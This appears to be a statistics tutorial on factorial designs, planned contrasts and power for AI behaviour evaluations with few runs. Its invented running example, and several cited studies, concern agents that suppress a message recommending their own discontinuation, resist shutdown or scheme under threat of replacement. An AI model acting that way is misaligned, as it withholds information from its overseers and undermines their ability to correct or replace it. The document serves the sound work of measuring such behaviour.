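# Full factorial designs and focused contrasts for AI behaviour evaluations with few runs

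## Runs, factors, cells and the choice of design

A behaviour evaluation is an experiment that tests what an AI system does in a given situation, rather than what it can do. The evaluator sets up the situation, lets the system act and scores whether it showed a particular behaviour. The system is often an agent, which is a language model that uses email, files and other tools, and the behaviour might be leaking a document or withholding a message from a manager. Language models generate their output partly at random, so the same system can act differently when the same situation is repeated. Evaluators therefore run the test many times and report the rate at which the behaviour occurs.

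Evaluators usually also want to know what changes the rate. Does an agent withhold the message because someone plans to replace the agent, or because its instructions encourage it to act alone? Such questions belong to the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed around agricultural trials in the 1920s and 1930s. They had many circumstances that might affect the harvest and a limited number of plots, just as an evaluator has a limited number of runs.

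A run is one execution of the AI system in one condition, scored for the behaviour of interest, and the budget is the total number of runs available. A factor is a circumstance that the evaluator varies, and its levels are the values it takes. For example, a threat of replacement can be absent or present. A cell is one combination of levels, and the cell size is the number of runs in it. A scenario is the concrete situation or wording that presents a condition to the system. The threat might appear in an email about a new supplier or in a calendar entry for a decommissioning meeting, which would be two scenarios for the same cell.

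A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen factor levels. *MCMTC*, a guide to experiments on digital health programmes, gives a small example with two factors, text-message prompts and weekly online sessions, each either on or off. This makes four conditions, or cells, so 400 participants give about 100 per cell. Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of cells, which halves the number of runs per cell if the total is fixed. A focused design runs only the cells needed for one stated comparison.

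### Why the runs are few

Long tasks are expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The most expensive model cost $89.9 per task on average, and inference for the whole evaluation cost about $100,000. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to an agent, reports a cost per run of about $50 for one model and $150 for another. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

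The cost of a run also grows faster than the length of the task. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. Such costs limit repetition even at a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and for three of them it averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) crossed six models with five benchmarks and two kinds of feedback, giving 60 cells,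 and made 5 runs per task in each cell.

A person or a model must then read what the agent did. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) estimates that running evaluation suites can take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on language models in production. That figure is for companies monitoring deployed agents, so it is only a rough guide for research. Using language models as judges can also take human labour. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), another AISI study that used such judges, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues wrote a description of the forbidden act for each test environment and reworded the judges' instructions until misclassifications were rare.

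That study is an exception to the general scarcity of runs, with 628,653 across 23 models. But it had only 11 environments, several of them variations on one another, and it reports that the biggest bottleneck was building environments that could accommodate all its factors. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 35 manually reviewed scenarios and ran each one 25 times per model. A large total number of runs can therefore come from few scenarios, with few runs of each.

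### Why evaluators still vary many circumstances

A single comparison with everything else fixed would limit these costs, but it would leave rival explanations open, as Järviniemi and colleagues explain. Suppose researchers design a setup in which a model resists shutdown. The model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the result may reflect the fact that a carefully crafted prompt can get a language model to do almost anything. Varying whether the model is under threat helps to separate these two explanations, and varying other circumstances helps to test others.

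In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of earlier tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Those tests had at most a few dozen scenarios, and each scenario combined several possible causes. Their benchmark varies the agent's long-term goal, the pressure on it (for instance, the threat of replacement if it fails), the hints it receives and the oversight it is under.

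Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace an older argument for factorial designs to Fisher. He held that experimenters rarely know in advance that one factor acts independently of the others, and that a conclusion has a wider basis when the experimenter varied the other conditions than when they were kept constant. Every run in a factorial design also contributes to the estimate for every factor, so adding factors appears to require few extra runs. There is some reason to expect factors to interact in language models. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* recommends factorial designs on the ground that a model's output depends on the specific combination of elements in its prompt, which changing one element at a time would miss.

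Crossing every candidate factor soon takes more runs than an evaluation can make. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a survey for US defence testers, warns that the factors in even a simple document-search system quickly become infeasible to test. Järviniemi and colleagues used twelve factors with two to eight levels each. A full factorial would have needed about 7.4 million cells per environment, more than ten times the total number of runs they made, and they drew combinations at random instead. Zhang and colleagues crossed five kinds of threat with seven industries, but not with their seven kinds of opportunity for misconduct, because not every opportunity is a credible response to every threat. That left 35 of a possible 245 combinations.

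### An example with 160 runs

The example used from here on, including all its numbers, is invented. It resembles a situation in Järviniemi and colleagues, where a model decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see and may suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The question is whether a threat of replacement makes an agent suppress a message. The threat is factor A. Three other factors may also matter: a conflict between the agent's goal and its managers' (B), a statement that humans will review its actions (C) and an instruction to act independently (D). Each factor is either absent or present. The evaluator can do at most 160 runs and considers three ways to use them.

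| Design | Factors varied | Cells | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | A | 2 | 80 |
| Four cells | A and B | 4 | 40 |
| Sixteen cells | A, B, C and D | 16 | 10 |

In the two-cell design, the evaluator has to fix each of B, C and D at one chosen level. In the four-cell design, the evaluator has to do this only for C and D. All three designs put 80 runs under threat and 80 under no threat, but they differ in the circumstances surrounding the threat.

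Suppose the true suppression rates follow one of two patterns. In Truth 1, the threat raises the rate from 20% to 50% whether or not there is a goal conflict. In Truth 2, the rate is 50% when threat and conflict are both present and 20% otherwise. C and D have no effect in either pattern, so the sixteen cells repeat the rates of the four A-by-B combinations four times each. This is a simplification, because instructions to act independently were among the strongest influences that Järviniemi and colleagues found.

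Truth 2 is plausible. In the same study, the effects of threats were in the expected direction less consistently across models and environments than the effects of goal conflict. A threat that matters only in combination with certain other factors would produce this pattern, but so would differences between models.

### Simple effects, main effects and interactions

Yates's notation names each cell mean, here a suppression rate, after the factors present in that cell. The mean is (1) with neither factor, *a* with the threat alone, *b* with the conflict alone, and *ab* with both.

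A simple effect is the effect of one factor when all other factors are held at stated levels. The threat has two simple effects in this table of four cells, one without a goal conflict and one with it. Its main effect is the average of the two, and the interaction is the difference between them.

| Quantity | Formula | Truth 1 | Truth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither | (1) | 20% | 20% |
| Rate with threat only | *a* | 50% | 20% |
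| Rate with conflict only | *b* | 20% | 20% |
| Rate with both | *ab* | 50% | 50% |
| Simple effect of A without conflict | *a* − (1) | 30 points | 0 points |
| Simple effect of A with conflict | *ab* − *b* | 30 points | 30 points |
| Main effect of A | ½[(*a* − (1)) + (*ab* − *b*)] | 30 points | 15 points |
| Interaction of A and B | (*ab* − *b*) − (*a* − (1)) | 0 points | 30 points |

Under Truth 1 the distinction hardly matters, since both simple effects and the main effect are 30 points. Under Truth 2 the simple effects are 0 and 30 points, and the main effect is 15. That average is correct, but the threat does not have a 15-point effect either with or without the conflict. Statisticians have disputed since 1935 how useful such an average is when interactions are plausible. The interaction is the same if we swap the two factors. The conflict raises the rate by 0 points without the threat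 and by 30 with it, again a difference of 30.

Yates defined the interaction as half this difference, which would be 15 points in Truth 2. Under his definition, each simple effect of A equals the main effect minus or plus the interaction. In Truth 2, that gives 15 − 15 = 0 without the conflict and 15 + 15 = 30 with it. Below, "interaction" means the full difference unless the text says otherwise.

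Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale of measurement, because their effects can be additive in percentage points and not in odds, or the reverse. Järviniemi and colleagues compare odds instead of percentage points, because a rise from 1% to 5% seems to them a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. In the example, a rise from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds of suppression by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. That rise happens with and without the conflict in Truth 1, but only with it in Truth 2, so on both scales Truth 2 has an interaction and Truth 1 does not.

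All of these effects are contrasts. A contrast is a weighted sum of cell means whose weights add up to zero. The simple effect *a* − (1) gives one cell a weight of +1, another −1 and the rest 0, while the main effect gives each of the four cells a weight of +½ or −½. A planned contrast is one whose weights the evaluator fixes before seeing the data.

### Error and power

The table gives true rates, which evaluators can only estimate from a limited number of runs. The standard error is the typical difference between the estimate and the true rate over many imagined repetitions of the experiment. For a rate *p* estimated from *n* independent runs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Halving it therefore takes four times as many runs. At a true rate of 20%, for example, 25 runs give a standard error of 8 percentage points and 100 runs give 4.

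Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. A two-sided test at the conventional 5% level is significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be about 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The smallest detectable effect, meaning the one detected with 80% power, is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

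For one coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling the tested agents apart takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 repetitions and a 1-point improvement takes 36, which follows the same fourfold rule. Those small numbers apply to repetitions that each produce a whole benchmark score, which varies far less than a single yes-or-no result.

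### What a clean answer requires

A clear answer starts with an estimate of the quantity in question. "Does a threat of replacement make the agent suppress a message?" could refer to either of the two simple effects or to the main effect, and under Truth 2 these give three different answers. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) treats the choice of design as a matter of managing resources, and its considerations include whether the researcher wants main or simple effects, as well as the costs of adding conditions and subjects. For an AI evaluator, the corresponding costs are those of building another cell and making another run.

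The estimate must also be free of other effects. If the version of the prompt with the threat also introduces a goal conflict, the difference between the two versions combines both effects, and more runs cannot separate them. Zhang and colleagues left out the urgent deadlines used in earlier work so that they could attribute misconduct to the threat itself. However, each combination of threat and industry in their design has its own scenario with its own opportunity for misconduct, so a difference between two kinds of threat may partly reflect different opportunities.

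Finally, the estimate has to be precise enough to decide the question. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and coercion between AI agents, planned 40 runs in each arm of a cell. After correction for testing 216 cells, that was too few to detect any effect below 40 percentage points with 80% power, so the study based its conclusions on pooled estimates instead. A null result from too few runs is weak evidence that there is no effect, as *CogArena* (2026) acknowledges about the shortest of its behavioural tests. In the 160-run example, an estimated threat effect of 15 points with a 95% interval from −5 to 35 would be compatible with no effect, the full 30 points, and the average of the two.

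## Writing the question as a single contrast

The question "Does a threat of replacement matter?" is too vague to test. In the 160-run example, it could mean a simple effect of the threat or its main effect. The evaluator may also want to know whether a goal conflict changes the effect of the threat, or whether threat and conflict together produce suppression that neither produces alone.

An evaluator can turn each of these into a contrast by choosing weights for the four cells. *Contrast Analysis* (Haans, 2018), a tutorial for psychologists, writes the prediction as an inequality between cell means and moves every term to one side. If threat and conflict have an effect only in combination, *ab* should exceed the average of the other three rates, so *ab* − ⅓(1) − ⅓*a* − ⅓*b* should be above zero. Multiplying by 3 removes the fractions and gives weights of −1, −1, −1 and +3 for (1), *a*, *b*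 and *ab*.

| Question | (1) | *a* | *b* | *ab* | Value in Truth 1 | Value in Truth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the threat raise the rate when there is no conflict? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Does the threat raise the rate when there is a conflict? | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 30 | 30 |
| Does the threat raise the rate on average? | −½ | +½ | −½ | +½ | 30 | 15 |
| Does the conflict change the effect of the threat? | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 30 |
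| Is the rate higher with both than in the other cells? | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 | 60 | 90 |

The values are in percentage points. Those in the last row are three times the gap between *ab* and the average of the other cells, so the gap is 20 points in Truth 1 and 30 in Truth 2. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the units but not the result of the test.

A cell with a weight of zero is not needed to answer the question, so a focused design for the effect of the threat under conflict can leave out both cells without a conflict. Using weights of ½, as in the third row, assumes that agents with and without a conflict count equally. If only one deployed agent in ten has a goal conflict, the weights for the average effect in deployment are −0.9, +0.9, −0.1 and +0.1. Under Truth 2, that average is 3 points instead of 15.

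Researchers often make a specific prediction but test something else. *Some Things You Learn Aren't So* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1995) gives an invented example with 20 patients, male and female, each treated by a male or a female therapist. The researchers predict that female patients with female therapists will do best and female patients with male therapists next best, with both groups of male patients tied for last. They call this an interaction and run the standard interaction test, which doesn't test the predicted order of the four means. It gives an F of 5 (p = 0.04). For a single contrast, F is the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error. A contrast with weights of +3, +1, −2 and −2, which follow the predicted order, gives an F of 27.8 on the same data.

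### A planned contrast or an overall test

Many analyses begin with an overall test of whether any cells differ, but a significant result shows only that the true rates are not all equal. Brauer and McClelland (2005), in *L'utilisation des contrastes dans l'analyse des données*, object that such tests address vague questions, while most hypotheses in psychology make quite precise predictions. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) raises the same problem for factors with more than two levels, where the overall test gives very little information about the source of an effect.

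The overall test also needs more runs than a contrast. Four cell means can differ in three independent ways, so the overall test has 3 degrees of freedom, while a contrast has 1. Each degree of freedom adds random variation to the test statistic, so keeping false positives at 5% requires a threshold of 7.81 for the overall test, compared with 3.84 for a contrast.

Noncentrality measures the strength of the true effect relative to this noise. For a single contrast, it is the square of the true effect in standard errors. For 80% power, the single-contrast test needs an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or a noncentrality of 7.85, while the overall test with 3 degrees of freedom needs a noncentrality of 10.90. Noncentrality grows in proportion to the number of runs, so if the contrast captures all the differences between the cells, the overall test needs 10.90/7.85 = 1.39 times as many runs.

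Suppose the threat has four levels instead of two: none, a rumour, a plan and a fixed date. The suppression rates rise linearly across these levels, from 20% to 29%, 38% and 47%. The usual weights for a linear trend over four levels are −3, −1, +1 and +3. With 40 runs per level, this contrast has 80% power. The overall test on the same 160 runs has about 64% power, and it would need about 222 runs in total to reach 80%.

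### What a wrong prediction costs

The advantage depends on the trend being close to linear. With equal cell sizes, the share of the variation between cells that a contrast captures is

(Σ*cᵢpᵢ*)² / [Σ*cᵢ²* × Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²],

where the *cᵢ* are the weights, the *pᵢ* are the cell rates and *p̄* is the average rate. This is the squared correlation between the weights and the rates. The noncentrality of the contrast is the same share of the total, so the linear contrast needs fewer runs than the overall test only if it captures more than 7.85/10.90, or 72%, of the variation. The table below treats runs as equally variable at every level.

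| True rates at the four levels | Share captured by the linear contrast | Runs needed, compared with the overall test |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 29, 38, 47% | 100% | 28% fewer |
| 20, 20, 50, 50% | 80% | 10% fewer |
| 20, 20, 20, 50% | 60% | 20% more |
| 20, 50, 50, 20% | 0% | no number is enough |

A linear contrast therefore still works fairly well when the behaviour jumps in the middle of the scale. It works less well when only the most explicit threat has an effect, and it cannot detect a rise followed by an equal fall, however many runs the evaluator makes. An evaluator who expects the agent to react only to a fixed replacement date should compare that level with the other three.

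A wrong contrast can also be significant. Haans uses invented exam grades for 20 students in four rows of a lecture hall, with averages of 7, 7, 6 and 2 from front to back. A contrast testing whether front-row students do better than everyone else is significant (p = 0.026), even though the first two rows have the same average. That contrast accounts for only 17.6% of the variation between rows, compared with 75.3% for a linear decline.

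These advantages hold only if the evaluator fixes the weights before seeing the data. Suppose that four cells do not truly differ, and the evaluator chooses the weights that best match the observed rates. The contrast then captures all the random variation between the cells, but the evaluator still compares it with the threshold for 1 degree of freedom, so it exceeds that threshold about 28% of the time instead of 5%. *Contrasts and Interactions Redux*, Rosnow and Rosenthal's reply to their critics, warns against confusing planned with unplanned contrasts. Choosing comparisons afterwards and correcting for it does not restore lost precision either. *Not Another Post Hoc Paper* notes that post hoc comparisons can reduce power as well as increase false positives. Testing several planned contrasts can also require a correction, depending on the claims they support.

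### One cell against the other three

The weights −1, −1, −1 and +3 seem designed for Truth 2, in which the rate is 50% when threat and conflict are both present and 20% otherwise. With 40 runs per cell, the 30-point gap between *ab* and the average of the other cells has a standard error of 8.7 points. The gap is therefore 3.4 standard errors from zero, which gives the contrast about 93% power, compared with about 84% for the overall test on the same runs.

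The interaction contrast (+1, −1, −1, +1) also equals 30 points under Truth 2, but its standard error is 13.5 points, so its power is only about 60%. Its standard error is larger than that of the one-against-three contrast, even though both use the same 160 runs, because it adds the variation of all four cells at full weight. The one-against-three contrast averages three cells to form its baseline, which cancels some of their random variation.

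This contrast can be significant even when there is no interaction. Suppose that threat and conflict each add 15 points regardless of the other, so that the four rates are 20%, 35%, 35% and 50%. There is no interaction in percentage points, yet *ab* is 20 points above the average of the other cells. With 40 runs per cell, the contrast would be significant about 61% of the time. Truth 1, in which the conflict has no effect, also gives a gap of 20 points and a significant result about 62% of the time.

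Abelson's *Vulnerability of Contrast Tests to Simpler Interpretations* (1996) raises this problem in a commentary on Rosnow and Rosenthal. Abelson supports focused contrasts but warns that a contrast for a whole pattern often overlaps with a simple effect or main effect of much less interest. In the example, the one-against-three contrast captures two-thirds of the variation between the additive rates, so a significant result does little to distinguish the two patterns. It supports the claim that suppression is more common with both factors than in the other cells on average, but it doesn't show that either factor is harmless alone.

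### Testing the leftover pattern

One remedy is to test the variation between cells that the contrast leaves unexplained. Abelson and Prentice (1997), in *Contrast Tests of Interaction Hypotheses*, urge researchers to examine this leftover variation for patterns that may suggest a more detailed hypothesis. It equals the total variation between cells minus the variation explained by the contrast, and with four cells it has 2 degrees of freedom. For the one-against-three contrast, the leftover variation consists of the differences among (1), *a* and *b*. Nothing is left over under Truth 2, where these three rates are equal, but a third of the variation between cells is left over with the additive rates of 20%, 35%, 35% and 50%.

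*A critical comment on residual tests in the analysis of planned contrasts* (Richter, 2015) describes how researchers interpret the two tests together. Abelson and Prentice call the outcome canonical if the contrast is significant and the leftover is not, meaning that the data fit the prediction and the deviations look random. They call it ecumenical if both are significant, because the data resemble the prediction but also show a pattern it does not explain. Brauer and McClelland are stricter and accept a contrast as an adequate description only when the leftover is not significant.

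Richter objects to relying on a non-significant result because, with few runs, the leftover test may lack the power to find a real difference. A researcher who wants a canonical outcome therefore has a reason to keep the sample small. In the example, with the additive rates and 40 runs per cell, the leftover test is significant only about 35% of the time. The contrast and the leftover test are nearly independent, so about 40% of such evaluations would produce a canonical outcome for a pattern with no interaction in percentage points.

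A canonical outcome also doesn't rule out other explanations. In one of Richter's invented examples, a researcher predicts that students prepare longer for harder exams. The linear contrast is significant (p = 0.046) and the leftover variation is not (p = 0.08). But the contrast for a rival theory, that students give up when an exam is too hard, fits the same data better (p = 0.02). Richter recommends comparing such rivals with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one pattern than under another. The data are 2.94 times as probable under the rival theory, which is weak evidence for it. An evaluator could compare "only together" with "each adds something" in the same way.

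The interaction contrast is still the safer choice for a claim that the conflict changes the effect of the threat, despite its lower power. Under the additive rates, it is significant only about 5% of the time, as it should be. The leftover test is a useful warning when significant, but gives little reassurance otherwise.

Psychologists have also disputed how to interpret an interaction. Rosnow and Rosenthal define it as what remains after subtracting the main effects. Under Truth 2, the main effects alone would predict rates of 12.5%, 27.5%, 27.5% and 42.5%. The actual rates differ by +7.5, −7.5, −7.5 and +7.5 points, and Rosnow and Rosenthal argue that researchers who claim an interaction should interpret these residuals, not just the cell means. In their reply, *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized*, Petty, Fabrigar, Wegener and Priester warn that this can lead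 to nonsensical conclusions. For example, the residual of +7.5 for the cell with neither factor could suggest that their joint absence encourages suppression, though the rate there is the same 20% as with either factor alone. The traditional reading, as a difference between differences, avoids this problem and gives 30 points whether the evaluator calculates it from the rates or from the residuals.

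### Percentage points or odds

The interaction contrast still depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the threat raises suppression from 10% to 20% without a conflict and from 40% to 60% with one.

| | No threat | Threat | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 10% (odds 1:9) | 20% (odds 1:4) | 10 points | 2.25 |
| Conflict | 40% (odds 2:3) | 60% (odds 3:2) | 20 points | 2.25 |

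In percentage points, the conflict doubles the effect of the threat. On the odds scale there is no interaction, because the threat multiplies the odds by 2.25 in both settings. With the additive rates of 20%, 35%, 35% and 50%, the interaction appears only on the odds scale. The threat adds 15 points in both settings, but its odds ratio is 2.15 without the conflict and 1.86 with it.

An interaction can even have opposite directions on the two scales. If the rate without a conflict rose from 5% to 15% instead, the threat's effect would still be larger under conflict in percentage points (20 against 10), but its odds ratio would be smaller (2.25 against 3.35). Data Colada's *Unexpectedly Difficult Statistical Concepts*, a series of blog posts, covers this problem in logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, where the sign of an interaction estimate need not match the sign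 of its effect on the outcome.

Odds ratios are useful when base rates vary widely. A model that suppresses 2% of messages cannot fall by 10 points, and one at 95% cannot rise by 10, so effects in percentage points tend to shrink near 0% and 100%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, and they want a measure that treats these changes as about equal. Their analysis pools models and environments by giving each combination its own base rate and assuming that a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount in all of them. It has no interaction terms, so it also assumes that a threat multiplies the odds equally with and without a goal conflict.

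Percentage points show practical consequences more directly than odds ratios do. At the rates in the table above, the threat would cause 100 additional suppressions per 1,000 deployments without a conflict and 200 per 1,000 with one. Someone deciding where to add human review needs those numbers, and the odds ratio, which is 2.25 in both settings, would not show this difference. Percentage points are also easier to average. If the two settings are equally common, the threat raises the overall rate from 25% to 40%, and this 15-point increase is the average of 10 and 20. The odds ratio for the overall rates is 2.0, even though it is 2.25 in each setting.

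Percentage points are therefore the better choice when the question is how much more often a single system will show the behaviour. Odds ratios suit comparisons of influence across models with very different base rates. The evaluator should choose the scale and the weights before seeing the data, and publish all the cell rates so that readers can calculate the contrast on the other scale.

### Interactions that survive a change of scale

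Some interactions do not depend on the choice of scale. Geoffrey Loftus showed in 1978 that a change of scale can remove an interaction unless the lines cross in a plot of the cell means. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) reviews his argument. In the example, the lines would cross if the threat raised suppression from 20% to 40% without a conflict but lowered it from 50% to 30% with one. Any scale that preserves the order of the rates would still show a rise in one setting and a fall in the other. Neither factor's effect reverses in the rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, which is why the odds scale can remove their interaction.

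Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give the rule that a change of scale cannot remove an interaction if it is larger than the smaller of the two main effects, with the interaction measured in Yates's half-sized version. In the table above, the main effects are 15 and 35 points and the half-sized interaction is 5, so a change of scale could remove it. The rule applies to main effects too, so the smallest of the three effects is always the one that a change of scale might remove, even when it is statistically significant.

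Truth 2 is a borderline case, since both main effects and the half-sized interaction are 15 points. If the three lower rates are exactly equal, no change of scale can remove the interaction, because equal rates remain equal on every scale. But 40 runs per cell cannot establish exact equality. Even if the evaluator observed 20% in both (1) and *a*, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −18 to +18 points. If each factor alone raised the rate slightly, some order-preserving scale could remove the interaction, although it might be a very contrived one. The odds scale would not remove it at rates of 20%, 22%, 22% and 50%, where the odds ratio for the threat is 1.13 without the conflict and 3.55 with it.

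A more practical worry is that the measure may be limited in what it can register. Garcia-Marques and colleagues describe runners with two incentives to train. Entering a race early adds two training runs a week and having a running partner adds one, whether or not the runner has the other incentive. Running 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week gives race times of 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes, so the incentives appear to interact only because extra training has diminishing returns. An agent could show a similar pattern if threat and conflict each made it slightly more inclined to suppress the message, but it acted only when the inclination was strong enough. The evaluator might then see 30% suppression in the cell with both threat and conflict, and none in the other three.

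For someone deploying the agent, that interaction is real, because the behaviour occurs only when both factors are present. The interaction is much weaker evidence that the conflict changes how the agent responds internally to a threat. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest measuring the same thing in several ways, since the same distortion is unlikely to occur in each. An evaluator could test the agent in scenarios where suppression is already fairly common without either factor, so that a small effect of the threat alone could change the measured rate.

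## Precision and power from a fixed budget

The weights of a contrast decide which question it answers, and they also decide how precisely a given number of runs can answer it. The variance of the rate in a single cell is the square of its standard error, or *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Multiplying the rate by a weight *c* multiplies the variance by *c*². If the runs in different cells are independent, their variances add up, even when some weights are negative, because subtracting an uncertain number introduces as much uncertainty as adding it. The standard error of a contrast is therefore

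√[Σ *cᵢ*² *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*nᵢ*],

where *cᵢ*, *pᵢ* and *nᵢ* are the weight, true rate and size of each cell. For the interaction under Truth 2 with 40 runs per cell, for example, the weights are all +1 or −1, three rates are 20% and one is 50%. This gives √[(3 × 0.16 + 0.25)/40], the 13.5 points used above.

The evaluator has to guess the rates before the experiment. Assuming 50% everywhere is cautious because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at that rate, where it equals 0.25. The standard error at a rate of 20% is 80% as large as at 50%, and at 5% it is 44% as large.

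In *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response*, Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025) reanalyse an experiment that shows how a contrast's weights affect its precision. Ninety-six Californian lawyers each received an email from a supposed client accused of drunk driving. The emails signalled the client's race, gender and income, which makes eight cells of 12 lawyers. The lawyers answered 18 of 48 emails from clients with white-sounding names and 9 of 48 from clients with black-sounding names, a main effect of about 19 percentage points. By the formula, its standard error is 8.8 points, so the effect is 2.1 standard errors from zero. The four simple effects of race, one for each combination of gender and income, are 25, 0, 25 and 25 points. Their standard errors range from 15 to 19 points, and none of the effects is more than about 1.4 standard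 errors from zero. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of discrimination on average but can't show which clients are affected.

### What 160 runs can detect

The next table shows the formula's results for the three designs when all rates are near 50%. Each entry gives the standard error in percentage points, with the smallest detectable effect in brackets.

| Quantity | Two cells of 80 | Four cells of 40 | Sixteen cells of 10 |
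|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of A | cannot estimate | 7.9 (22) | 7.9 (22) |
| Simple effect of A, with every other factor at a stated level | 7.9 (22) | 11.2 (31) | 22.4 (63) |
| Interaction of A and B | cannot estimate | 15.8 (44) | 15.8 (44) |

In every design, the difference between the 80 runs under threat and the 80 without it has a standard error of 7.9 points. This difference is a simple effect in the two-cell design and the main effect in the other two.

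Going from four cells to sixteen therefore doesn't make the estimate of the main effect less precise. CADIO, a centre for research on improving health interventions, explains that a factorial experiment doesn't need many participants in every condition, contrary to a common belief, because a main effect depends on the number of participants at each level of the factor, across all conditions. In one of CADIO's examples, testing six components of a programme to help people stop smoking would have needed over 3,000 participants in six separate experiments, but needed about 500 in one factorial experiment.

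The sixteen-cell design estimates the simple effect less precisely than the two-cell design. In the sixteen-cell design, the effect of the threat when there is a conflict but no statement about human review or instruction to act independently depends on two cells, or 20 of the 160 runs. An estimate of 30 points would have a 95% interval from −14 to 74. The two-cell design uses all 160 runs for this comparison, so its standard error is about a third as large.

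An evaluator can recover some precision by averaging over factors that seem unimportant. If the question specifies only the conflict, the evaluator can average over C and D in the sixteen-cell design and compare 40 runs with 40, which brings the standard error back to 11.2 points. If the question also specifies C, the comparison is 20 runs against 20 and the standard error is 15.8 points. These averages answer the original question only if the factors averaged over don't change the effect of the threat.

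Three formulas give the figures for other budgets. With *N* runs in total and rates near 50%, the standard error is 1/√*N* for a main effect, 2/√*N* for a two-way interaction and √(*k*/(2*N*)) for a simple effect in a design with *k* equal cells. Detecting an effect of 30 percentage points with 80% power takes about 90 runs for a main effect, 175 for a simple effect in a four-cell design, 350 for a two-way interaction and 700 for a simple effect in a sixteen-cell design.

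The rule that adding factors does not reduce the precision of a main effect assumes that each new factor has two levels and that the runs stay evenly divided on the factor of interest. With three levels of threat, any comparison between two of them uses only two-thirds of the runs, and the standard error rises from 7.9 to 9.7 points. With two levels, dividing the runs 120 to 40 between threat and no threat would raise it from 7.9 to 9.1. CADIO adds that detecting a new factor's effect requires a larger sample if that effect is expected to be smaller than the others.

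Equal cells are not the best choice for every contrast, however. For a fixed budget, a contrast's standard error is smallest when the number of runs in each cell is proportional to the absolute value of the cell's weight times √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A main effect gives all four cells weights of the same absolute value, so equal cells suit it if the rates are similar. When all rates are near 50%, the best split for comparing *ab* with the average of the other three cells puts half of the runs in *ab*, which lowers the standard error from 9.1 to 7.9 points. This split makes estimates of other contrasts, such as the interaction, less precise.

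### Why interactions need more runs

In the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size...*, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, gives the rule of thumb that an interaction takes 16 times as much data to estimate as a main effect. The 16 is four times four.

The first factor of four comes from the standard error. A main effect weights each cell by ½ or −½, and an interaction weights each cell by 1 or −1. With the same number of runs in each cell, the interaction therefore has exactly twice the main effect's standard error, whatever the rates are. Reducing it to match the main effect's takes four times as many runs.

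The second factor of four comes from Gelman's assumption that an interaction is typically half as large as the main effect. For example, if a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in another, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. Detecting an effect half as large with the same power requires half the standard error, which again takes four times as many runs.

In the 160-run example, the design has 80% power for a main effect of 22 points. An interaction half that size would be 11 points: the threat would add 16.5 points without a conflict and 27.5 with one. The standard error of the interaction is 15.8 points, so the true value is 0.7 standard errors from zero and the estimate will be significant about 10% of the time. The evaluator would need 2,560 runs to have 80% power for this interaction.

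The factor is 16 only if the interaction is half the main effect. In general it is (2 × main effect ÷ interaction)². Gelman's later post explaining the rule gives cases where the factor is 4 or 1. The table includes those cases and two others.

| Effect of the threat without conflict | With conflict | Main effect | Interaction | Runs needed for the interaction, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
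| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 9 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| −10 | 50 | 20 | 60 | less than half |

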